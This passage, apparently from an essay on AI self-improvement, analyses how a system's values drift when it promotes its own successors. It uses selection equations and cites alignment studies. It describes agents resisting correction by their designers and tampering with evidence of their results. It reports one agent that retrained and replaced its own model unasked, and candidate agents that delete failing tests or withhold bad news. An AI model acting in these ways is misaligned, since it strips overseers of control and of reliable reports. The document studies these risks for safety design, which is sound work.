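Theorem 16 nearly answers the designer's question, but it assumes an agent that already acts optimally, and such an agent has no use for a promotion loop. A self-improving system is worth building only if its current version could do better, and in that case a successor with different values can be promoted because it is more skilled.

Suppose the current version earns 0.5 a step by its own value function. A candidate neglects a tenth of what that function rewards but is twice as effective at the rest, so it earns 0.9 a step. The current version promotes it, correctly by its own standard. But the new version gives no weight to the neglected tenth, and it will judge the next candidate. To account for this, the current version would have to forecast all the later promotions too, and it probably can't. A separate limit on the loss since the original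 version would catch the problem, but then promotion would no longer depend on the value function alone.

Perfect foresight is also a demanding assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens without it. The misalignment does not grow over time if the agent has slightly wrong values, an inaccurate model of the world or the wrong discount factor, but it can grow exponentially if the agent tends to choose actions that are not quite the best.

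For example, if the chess agent with γ = 0.9 can make errors worth up to 0.05, it may accept a successor that plays well for 44 steps and then earns nothing forever. The successor loses 5 points from that point on, but discounting reduces the loss to 5 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.048, today. By accepting the successor, the agent commits itself to the later loss. An agent that could not modify itself would avoid the loss on reaching step 44, because it would then count for the full 5 points.

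The current version's value function cannot recognize some improvements in the next version. Hibbard points out that an agent cannot assess a better model of the world by looking forward, because it would have to make the forecast with the model it already has. If the agent judges a rival model by its current one, the rival's predictions look wrong wherever the two differ. The agent has to compare how well each model explains what has already happened. A promotion objective therefore needs a record of past predictions as well as a forecast, or it may reject some of the capability gains it is meant to find.

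The guarantee in Theorem 16 also holds only along the path the agent takes. A successor may act badly in situations that should never arise under the current policy. For example, if the chess agent never opens with a certain pawn, it loses nothing by adopting a successor that plays nonsense after that opening. This is harmless as long as the agent's beliefs are right. But a system could satisfy the theorem and still fail tests of its values, because those tests often use situations the system would not normally get into. People who try to manipulate the system often use such situations too.

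The theorem also does not stop the agent from tampering with its evidence. The realistic chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report every game as a win.

### Resistance to correction

Everitt and colleagues assume that the original utility function captures what people want. If it doesn't, a realistic agent preserves the mistake. Suppose the designer decides that the chess agent should go easy on beginners, which would lower its score by the original function from 0.5 to 0.3 a step. The agent values its future at 5 without the correction and at 3 with it, so it would give up anything worth less than 2 to prevent the correction, by the same calculation that led it to refuse the bad rewrite.

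Koen Holtman found this behaviour in simulations for *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). Without an extra safeguard, his simulated agent put effort into influencing the people who could change its utility function. Holtman added a layer that compensates the agent for what it expects to lose through an authorised change, so it gains nothing by resisting. In the chess example, the compensation would be the missing 2 points. He proved that the layer works in a large class of environments, as long as nothing in them is strong enough to break it.

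An agent may resist learning for the same reason. Some designs let the utility function change as the agent learns more about what people want. A realistic agent evaluates that process with its current function and expects the later function to make it pursue different goals, so it has a reason to switch the learning off. Designers can avoid this by fixing the utility function as something like "what the user would approve of" and letting only the agent's beliefs about the user change. The agent may also modify itself to stop exploring, because it gives up some expected utility each time it tries an action it thinks inferior, even though it needs to explore to discover that its beliefs are wrong.

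A promotion objective therefore cannot give the current version a veto over corrections. The current version can help judge changes that nobody has authorised, but people outside the loop need a way to override its judgement and make the changes they have decided on.

Language models are a harder case because nobody has given them a utility function to consult. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's goals might change once it examines them. They call a property reflectively stable if a system that could modify itself would preserve it. An agent on a long task has to notice when a plan is failing and reconsider it in light of the goal it serves. They worry that an agent that learns to do this at every level may one day reconsider its highest goal, find that it doesn't endorse it, and drop it.

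One experiment measured stepping back by giving models quadratic equations that do not factor, telling them to start by factoring, and recording when they switched to the quadratic formula. A separate experiment tested how strongly the models moved towards stable preferences. Larger, more capable models showed more of the worrying kind of stepping back and had less stable preferences. But both comparisons used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date, and Mazeika and colleagues later found that larger models have more consistent preferences, which points the other way. So it is better to test each system for goal preservation than to assume it as a law.

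### When each version loosens the rule a little more

A judge that changes along with the system is vulnerable to what is sometimes called a Schelling shift. Suppose a system would work faster if it cared slightly less about a constraint, such as never misleading users. The original version is sure that 95% of its present commitment would still be enough, so it allows a cut to 95% and no further. Its successor makes the same calculation but starts from 95%, so it allows a cut to 90.25%, which the original would not have accepted.

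If every version allows the next to lose 5% of its remaining commitment, about 60% is left after ten rounds. Small losses add up this way over a series of drug trials too, but here they can also speed up, because the commitment is part of what makes the system reluctant to weaken it. Suppose the permitted cut is 5 percentage points divided by the fraction of the commitment that remains, so the original can cut 5 points and a version with half the commitment can cut 10. After five rounds the commitment is still above 70% and little seems wrong, but it falls to about 25% after ten rounds and 5% after eleven.

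A realistic agent with perfect foresight would reject the first cut because it would predict where the series of cuts leads. A real system would have to estimate how a smarter version of itself will treat a constraint to which that version gives less weight. People find such predictions hard even about their own future selves. The effects may also appear many versions later, in a situation no test covered, and the designer might then have trouble tracing them to a cut that looked safe.

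The obvious fix is to keep the original version as the judge, so that every candidate has to meet the same standards. But the original is also the least capable version in the series, and each promotion widens the capability gap between it and the candidates it has to judge.

### Judging a successor smarter than the judge

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this the problem of Vingean reflection in a 2015 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that a writer cannot predict exactly what a character much smarter than the writer would do. If the current version could predict every action its successor would take, it would already be as capable as the successor. So it has to trust the successor for general reasons, without checking each action.

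Judging a stronger successor is easy in Go. A weak player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win, and AlphaGo Zero's evaluator needs only the result of each game, which the rules determine for both players. Nothing equally clear determines whether a long, complicated plan was honest or good for the people it affected.

A judge can accept a proven conclusion without having thought of it, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it hard for the current version to trust its successor's proofs. Suppose the current version reasons in a formal system T, and the successor will act only when it can prove in T that the action is good. To trust the successor, the current version has to establish that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", T can already prove S itself. If T could prove this conditional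 for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones, and would be useless.

The current version can still vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system. But that successor can vouch only for an even weaker one, so each promotion reduces reasoning power, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. Fallenstein and Soares described partial ways around this obstacle, but no complete one.

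Current systems run tests instead of proving theorems, so Löb's result does not directly limit them. They still face the informal version of the problem. A judge that can't follow a candidate's reasoning has to rely on the candidate's results and explanations, and a capable candidate with bad values could make both look good.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed strengthening the judge. A single copy of the current version may be too weak to assess the candidate, but the designer can run a thousand copies for a week. One copy reads the candidate's logs, others look for situations in which it misbehaves, and others check their findings. The copies split each question into smaller parts and pass these to further copies, until each part is easy enough for one copy to answer. They can also replay a decision as often as they like, though the candidate had only seconds to make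 it. If the group is more capable than the candidate, the current version's values can still decide the promotion. Copies of the promoted version then form a stronger group to judge the next candidate.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried a form of this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), where a system learned to solve algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, by breaking them into easier ones. These problems divide cleanly and have checkable answers. It is less clear that the question of whether a system would deceive us if it had the chance can be divided in the same way. A thousand copies also share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent judges. The group must also preserve its members' values, which human organisations often fail to do.

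Giving the judge extra copies and time is still the most promising answer here, because it raises the judge's ability without retraining it. It works only if the extra copies and time can make up for the difference in capability between the judge and the next version, which favours small promotions over large ones.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that many AI systems would decline to build a successor because they couldn't be sure it would share their values. Salib starts with the usual case for worrying about advanced AI: capable systems can have any goals, they tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever those goals are, and giving them the right goals is hard. He argues that the same concerns apply to an AI that is thinking about building a better AI.

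Keeping a promotion objective unchanged can still produce changed values, as an example from Salib illustrates. Suppose a system is rewarded in training for producing paper clips, happens to make them by bending wire, and comes to value bending. It then trains a stronger successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but the original system wanted bent metal, so by the original's standards the successor is a failure. The original can't copy its real goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody, including the system itself, knows how to read.

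Making an exact copy avoids retraining, but the copy's goals can still conflict with the original's. If a system wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, a perfect copy will want to maximise its own bending, and the two will compete for wire. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. Faster hardware is a safer improvement, although he notes that a mind running thousands of times faster could develop different priorities.

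According to Salib, whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning its successors. If it recognises the risk before it can align successors, it pauses, though it may already have improved itself somewhat; it never needs to pause if it can align them first. Salib expects recognition to be the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so he predicts that progress will level off for a time around human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The shorter essay *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* reaches much the same conclusion.

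frmsaul (2026) replied to this line of argument in a LessWrong post of 5 December 2026, *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*. The post accepts that AIs might refuse to build successors but suggests that their values could be "wider" than human ones. People are comfortable only in a narrow range of temperatures, while robots can operate in a much wider one. Human values may be narrow in the same way, since a future with almost everything people care about can still seem dreadful if one thing is missing, such as conscious experience. A machine with wider values could accept a successor whose values were somewhat off target.

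The wider the judge's values, the more slowly a successor's score falls as its values move away from the judge's. Suppose a successor is 20% more effective and its values have shifted slightly. If the judge's values are narrow, the shift might reduce the future's worth by half, leaving 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of the present score, and the judge rejects the successor. If they are wide, the shift might reduce it by only 5%, leaving 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14, and the judge approves. This is a problem for a designer who relies on the current version to prevent drift, because a judge with wide values would approve changes that people, whose values are narrow, would find terrible.

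Alignment may also be easier for AI systems because they are better at alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. This weakens Salib's claim that alignment is roughly as hard for AI systems as for people, but it doesn't overturn the claim, because each of the ten failures came with a benchmark that could confirm a fix. A system whose core value is wire-bending would first need a benchmark for its own values.

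There is also little sign so far of the caution Salib expects. In experiments for Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model that powered its future instances, although nobody had told it to.

### Models that choose their own standards

Two recent experiments gave language models some control over the standard used to judge them. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards it gave itself. After each answer, the model chose a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The model assigning the rewards changed during training, so the standard changed with it, much as it does for a hedonistic agent.

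Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order, and all 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and one learned to say that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model this small may have had few settled values to begin with, but the results do show how little keeps a system from drifting when each version grades its own answers.

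Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, got a more orderly result when he let AI models edit the documents that define their guiding principles (*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, November 2026). Every model he tested added rules to be more honest, to protect people more diligently from harm, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it.

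Naam calls the result surprisingly positive, and most people would probably welcome the changes. But they fit poorly with the simplest form of goal preservation, which predicts that a system free to edit its goals will leave them alone. Perhaps the models were bringing an imperfect document closer to values they already had, in which case they judged the edit by their current values and approved it. To test this, someone would have to compare the models' choices before and after the edit, since a new rule in a document may not change what a model does. Unless somebody had decided on these changes beforehand, they count as value drift, even if they look attractive. The rule about the company needs the most scrutiny, because it changes how a model weighs the interests of the people responsible for correcting it.

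## How selecting for capability changes values

A promotion objective can change a system's values even if it doesn't measure them. If the candidates that code best also tend to take more shortcuts, promoting the best coders also selects for shortcuts. Breeders call this a correlated response, meaning that selection for one trait also changes another trait that varies with it. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and within a few generations spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails had also appeared.

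Breeders can estimate a correlated response, the change in one trait caused by selecting for another, from measurements of the present generation. If model versions inherit traits regularly enough, a designer can likewise measure a batch of candidates before promoting any of them and estimate how selecting for capability would change values.

### The Price equation

The most general tool is an equation that George Price published in 1970. As Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*, it splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts:

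Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's score on the trait, z̄ is the average score, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from the parents to their offspring. The relative fitness w is a parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so it averages 1. Δz is the change in score from a parent to its own offspring. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average over all parents.

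In a promotion loop, the parents are one round's candidates and the offspring are the new candidates made from the winner. Suppose four candidates take shortcuts in 10%, 14%, 16% and 20% of their tasks, an average of 15%, and the one at 20% wins on its coding score. It has w = 4 and the others have w = 0, so the covariance, which is the selection term, is the winner's shortcut rate minus the average, or 5 points. If the winner's offspring average 18%, the transmission term is −2 points, because their rate is 2 points below the winner's. The average shortcut rate then rises by 3 points between rounds.

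The equation requires only that every offspring has a parent. It assumes nothing about genes or normal distributions, so it applies to model versions as well as to foxes. But it is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". He replies that a child learning the game needs that answer, and that the equation is useful in the same way because it defines selection.

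To use it as a forecast, a designer has to know both terms in advance. The designer can estimate the selection term from the current candidates' scores. The transmission term is harder to estimate because it includes everything that happens between one promotion and the next batch: retraining, inherited memory, and any bias in the edits that the system proposes. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in self-training systems that choose tasks that look learnable and then keep whatever model the training produces. A promising task may still produce a useless update, so the researchers test the updated model on fresh questions before keeping it.

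In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects transmission to matter far more for AI systems than for animals. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an advanced system could design a descendant that has little in common with it. In his model, people decide which programs get computing resources but do not control which descendants a program proposes. Without further assumptions, even average fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

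Current systems may be closer to the biological case. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves. In the main run on software issues, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The paper then simulated the run with edits that neither helped nor hurt on average. The median best score was 0.51, against 0.50 in the real run, so selection among such edits would be enough to explain the progress, though other explanations remain possible. The analysis covers only benchmark scores, and edits that average out for capability could still push a value steadily in one direction.

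### The breeder's equation

If offspring resemble their parents in a regular way, a simpler equation gives a forecast:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, the selection differential S is the selected parents' average score minus the average of all candidates. The response R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and the heritability h² is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring keep. One analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run found a slope of 0.65 between the scores of parents and offspring, so parents that score 10 points above average should have offspring about 6.5 points above it.

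The equation needs a straight-line relationship between parents and offspring. According to Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, its validity depends strongly on normally distributed genotypes. For model versions, h² also has to account for luck in the test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, define it for loops that keep a change if it scores better:

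h² = s² / (s² + e²)

where s² is the variance of the candidates' true effects and e² is the variance of the measurement noise. They tested this with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. When 16 questions decided the winner, its real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Some rewrites were catastrophic, which made the distribution lopsided, and there the formula for normal distributions overstated how reliable the test was.

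### Several traits at once

To predict a side effect, the designer needs the version of the breeder's equation for several traits, known as the Lande equation. In the notation of Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, it is

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ is now a list of changes, one for each trait. G is a table with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. β is the selection gradient, which lists how much relative fitness rises with one more unit of each trait while the others stay the same. For a single trait i, the equation separates into

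Δz̄ᵢ = Gᵢᵢβᵢ + Σ Gᵢⱼβⱼ

with the sum taken over all the other traits j. The first part is the direct response and the sum is the correlated response.

Suppose a loop evolves coding agents whose capability has variance 1. Their readiness to take shortcuts, such as deleting a test they fail, has variance 0.25 and covariance 0.3 with capability. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the correlation is 0.3 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.6. Assume that the tests that score the agents have no noise, and that each new version copies its parent's traits exactly except for new edits. The edits scatter evenly around the parent's traits and restore the same variances and covariance each round.

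The size of the change also depends on the selection intensity, which the textbook chapter *Selection Response* defines as the selection differential divided by the standard deviation. Promoting the best of four candidates gives an intensity of about 1.03 on average, so 1 is a realistic round number.

When agents are selected on capability alone, the gradient is β = (1, 0). Each round, capability rises by 1 × 1 = 1 and readiness to take shortcuts rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. After five rounds, that readiness has risen by 1.5, which is three times its original standard deviation. The average agent is now more ready to take shortcuts than almost any agent in the first batch, although the promotion objective did not include this trait.

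### Holding one value still

Animal breeders often want to improve one trait without changing another, such as egg size in poultry. Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959), in *Restricted Selection Indices*, worked out how to do this with a score that combines the traits so that the expected change in the protected one is zero. For two traits, the weight on the protected trait is its covariance with the other trait divided by its own variance. Here that is 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2, so the index is

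I = capability − 1.2 × shortcuts

The covariance between this index and shortcuts is 0.3 − 1.2 × 0.25 = 0, so selecting on the index changes shortcuts only by chance. Its covariance with capability is 1 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.64. The variance of the index is also 0.64, so its standard deviation is 0.8. At an intensity of 1, capability therefore rises by 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8 a round, which is 20% less than it would rise if selection were on capability alone.

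Now suppose the agents also differ in a value the designer has not measured, such as how readily they leave bad news out of their reports. Its covariance is 0.2 with capability and zero with shortcuts.

| Selection on | Capability | Shortcuts | Withholding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | +1.00 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Capability − 1.2 × shortcuts | +0.80 | 0 | +0.25 |

The index was supposed to protect the system's values, but it makes the unmeasured value move further. Some agents score well partly because they take shortcuts, and the index removes that advantage. The remaining differences in capability have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. The loop still selects just as strongly, so it more heavily favours whatever else goes with high scores. In the Lande equation, the gradient on capability rises from 1 to 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so the unmeasured value changes by 0.2 × 1.25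 = 0.25 instead of 0.2.

The restriction looks worse if a designer needs a fixed amount of capability. The restricted loop takes 25% more rounds to reach it, so withholding rises by 0.31 for each unit of capability gained, compared with 0.20 without the restriction.

Restricting one value can also slow the change in another. If withholding bad news had a covariance of 0.1 with shortcuts, it would rise by (0.2 − 1.2 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.10 a round under the index, compared with 0.20 under selection on capability alone. With a covariance of −0.1, it would rise by 0.40. A designer who has never measured the value can't tell which case applies.

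Suppose the designer notices the problem and restricts both values. If withholding also has variance 0.25, its weight is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, and the capability gain falls to 0.69 a round. Another unmeasured value, related to capability in the same way and unrelated to the two restricted ones, would then rise by 0.29 a round. Each new restriction leaves less variation in capability to select on, and anything still correlated with that variation changes more each round.

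### Estimating the covariances

All these forecasts depend on G, and estimating G requires scoring the losing candidates as well as the winners. With 20 candidates, the estimated covariance of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.6. With 100 candidates, the standard error falls to about 0.06. The designer can collect these scores before promoting any candidate, but this takes considerable work if each candidate needs a long audit.

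Noise in the value test can lead a designer to choose the wrong weight. Suppose the test adds noise with variance 0.25, which doubles the measured variance of shortcuts to 0.5. The correct weight on the noisy score is still 1.2, but a designer who divides by the measured variance gets 0.6, and shortcuts keep rising by about 0.17 a round. Testing the same candidates twice would show how much of the variance is noise.

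Noise in the capability test makes values look steadier than they are. If the noise has the same variance as real capability, selecting on the score alone raises logged capability by 1.41, real capability by 0.71, and shortcuts by 0.21. The rise in shortcuts is still 0.3 times the real gain in capability, but only 0.15 times the logged gain.

The covariances in published comparisons of models vary too much to use here, although using them would take far fewer resources. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation between capability and misalignment scores of −0.45 in its original 21 models, +0.01 in a later batch of 13, and −0.16 in all 40 models. Within single organisations, even the sign of the correlation varied.

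Successive products from one company are not much better evidence. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, while the score for resisting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, went from 1.43 to 1.42. The correlated response appears to be about zero, but developers also train models to behave well, and that training could have cancelled an opposite effect of selecting for capability. A loop that selects only for capability might therefore give a different result.

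### Traits that spread during training

Selection also happens inside a single training run. In reinforcement learning a model produces many answers, and each update makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats the answers as the population and derives the Price equation for each update. The fitness w of an answer is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero for traits of the text itself, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produced it.

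They tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Between runs, the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. They then changed a wrong suggestion to a different wrong one and measured how far the model's answers followed it.

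Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, showed almost no such effect. These results fit the equation well. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so agreeing with it is not correlated with higher reward. When suggestions are right at least 50% of the time, agreement is correlated with higher reward, and the model learns to agree. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over 100 updates came within 0.033 of the measured change.

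The equation was about as accurate for features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, trained on school mathematics. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. Extrapolating the early trend would have predicted far too much change.

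Soubki and colleagues say their method accounts for changes but does not forecast them. Calculating w requires the updated model, so each covariance is available only after the update. The covariance shows that selection caused a change, which is useful in an audit, but it comes too late to prevent that update.

Researchers can predict some value changes from the training data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used the internal activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on a preference dataset to predict how training on it would change the model's values, without running the training. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741. That is high enough to suggest which values to monitor, but rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted sizes were right.

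### Forecasting a run from its first round

A five-week project published in July 2026 tested a forecast for a whole selection loop. The researcher fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to either favor risky gambles or tend to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each one with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the disposition again on a separate set of prompts.

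For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's answers were to three questions about its own coding habits. The model from before fine-tuning assigned this score.

The forecast uses two quantities. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Both are averages over the prompts. Then

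expected difference = spread × agreement

where the difference is the average value of the kept answers minus the average of all six. This is the correlated response again. In the coding example, the spread of shortcuts is 0.5 and their correlation with capability is 0.6, so the product is the same 0.3. The selection intensity is missing from the formula, but for six normally distributed scores the top two lie an average of 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so leaving it out makes little difference.

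The researcher checked the steps separately. Over 367 rounds, the product explained about 80% of the variance in the actual differences. The next round's value was also close to the average of the kept answers, with a mean error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. So the models mostly learned what the judge selected.

A forecast that used only first-round measurements and held spread and agreement constant afterward predicted a run's final value with a mean error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.431, which is easy to beat when the values move this much, but the forecast is still accurate enough for a designer to anticipate a large shift.

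Adding random noise to the forecast reproduced the irregular paths of real runs. Simulated runs changed direction 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.20 for real runs. The standard deviation of final values was 0.387 in the simulated runs and 0.370 in the real ones. The forecast's 80% ranges contained 89% of the actual final values, so they were slightly too wide.

Two interventions, each tried in a single experiment, suggest that a designer could use these quantities to steer a loop as well as to predict it. In one run, the six answers had become so alike that the judge's choice among them made little difference, and the value had stopped moving. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In another run, the value had climbed near the top of the scale. The researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answers,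 which set agreement to −1, and the value fell.

The project tested two small models in short loops with one training method, and it measured only risk preference and the models' statements about their own code. It did not select for capability, so the forecast would need to be tested again for a capability objective. Agreement would then be the correlation between capability scores and the value.

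### When the judge's agreement changes

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement. A judge with fixed preferences can still have a different agreement in every round, because agreement also depends on the answers it compares. Suppose a judge likes confident answers, and at first the confident answers are also the risky ones. After a few rounds of training, nearly every answer is confident and risky, so the judge chooses on something else, perhaps brevity. If the short answers happen to be the cautious ones, agreement goes from positive to negative.

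If the spread stays at 0.5 and agreement at 0.6, the value is forecast to rise by 0.3 a round, or 1.5 over five rounds. If agreement falls by 0.2 each round, the forecast changes are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, for a total of 0.5. When agreement starts near zero, the direction can depend on chance. A few lucky answers move the value slightly, which changes the next batch of candidates, and this may strengthen or reverse the judge's tendency. In one set of the project's runs that differed only in their random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others.

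Livestock breeders have the same difficulty with restricted indices. Mortimer and James (1987), in *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection*, describe an experiment that selected mice for weight gain while trying to hold their food intake constant. The results matched predictions for four generations, but then food intake began to change in the same direction as weight gain. In their own simulations of ten generations, a restriction with a fixed weight generally kept working only if a single gene affected the protected trait. Selection changes how common each gene is, which usually changes the traits' variance and covariance in different proportions, so the original weight is no longer correct.

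In the coding example, suppose the variance of shortcuts falls to 0.15 and their covariance with capability falls to 0.24. The correct weight is now 0.24 / 0.15 = 1.6. If the loop keeps using 1.2, shortcuts rise by 0.075 a round. That is a quarter of the original rate and easy to miss in a noisy test, but after twenty rounds the total rise is 1.5, as much as five unrestricted rounds produced at the start.

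Larger changes are possible if self-improvement also makes the system bigger. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared reasoning scores with truthfulness scores in older open models. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.989. Among models from other families above 7 billion parameters, it was higher than +0.78. The paper compared finished models, not candidates in a self-improvement loop, but a designer who assumed the Pythia correlation held for the larger models would have corrected in the wrong direction.

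Mortimer and James suggest re-estimating the covariances every generation. A designer could test every candidate's values in each round and recalculate the weights before the next promotion. This would have helped with the mice, but it still requires good measurements. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* found that the several-trait equation was of limited practical use for working out how breeders had selected in the past, partly because estimates of G were imprecise. Even with the true G, the equation did not fully recover the selection in simulated data.

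## Choosing the terms of the objective

A designer who can measure a candidate's values must then decide how the promotion objective uses that measurement. The designer can add it to the capability score, use it to exclude candidates, or rank it above capability. Each option can lead to a different candidate being promoted from the same batch.

This example uses four invented candidates. The current version is also the original, and it answers honestly 94% of the time. Distance measures how much a candidate's outputs differ overall from the original's.

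| Candidate | Capability gain | Honesty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 82% | 0.5 |
| B | +6 | 91% | 2 |
| C | +4 | 94% | 3 |
| D | +1 | 95% | 1 |

With G for the capability gain, V for honesty and K for distance, the main forms of objective are:

| Objective | Rule | Promotes | Protects | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Highest G | A | No values | Whatever goes with high scores spreads |
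| Weighted sum | Highest G + 0.5V | B | Measured values, at a price | Enough capability outweighs any loss |
| Distance penalty | Highest G − 2K | A | Behaviour in general, including values nobody measures | Small harmful changes cost little |
| Gate | Highest G among candidates with V ≥ 92 | C | Measured values, down to the limit | Test errors, and losses within the limit |
| Values first | Highest V, with G to break ties | D | Measured values | Capability hardly counts |
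| Locked value component | Highest G among candidates that leave the component alone | A, if its edit was elsewhere | The component itself | The rest of the system changes around it |

### Weighted sums and gates

With honesty weighted at 0.5, a one-point gain in capability offsets a two-point loss in honesty. Candidate B wins because its capability gain adds 6 to its score and its three-point loss in honesty subtracts 1.5. If Candidate A had gained 11 points in capability instead of 10, it would have won with honesty of 82%.

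With a higher weight on honesty, capability must rise more to offset the same loss of honesty, but it can still do so. Honesty can fall by at most 94 points, which lowers the sum by 47 at a weight of 0.5. Once capability has risen by more than 47 points in total, a series of promotions that each raise the sum can therefore end with a system that never answers honestly. A benchmark marked out of 100 would limit that total, but designers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, so the gains keep adding up. The breeders' restricted index is also a weighted sum, and it keeps a trait constant only while the covariances stay the same.

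A gate does not allow this trade. With a limit of 92% honesty, candidate A fails with a capability gain of 10 and would fail even with a gain of 1,000. Above the limit, though, extra honesty does not help a candidate get promoted. If dishonesty raises the capability score, selection will push honesty down to 92% and keep it there, so the limit has to be a level the designer could accept permanently.

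### Penalties on distance

A distance penalty can restrain changes in values that nobody thought to measure. The usual distance for language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the candidate gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the reference version, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two versions behave identically. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

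KL divergence takes no account of what the answers do. Suppose the original deceives its operators in 0.1% of its answers and a candidate does so in 10%, with nothing else changed. The divergence is

0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.37 nats

Another candidate is as honest as the original but opens every answer with a greeting, which the original did half the time. Its divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the greeting adds almost twice as much divergence as the deception.

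Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true performance changes as a model moves away from its starting point. They needed a true objective that was cheap to consult, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements and served as proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the large model's score R. With d = √KL, the results followed

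R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

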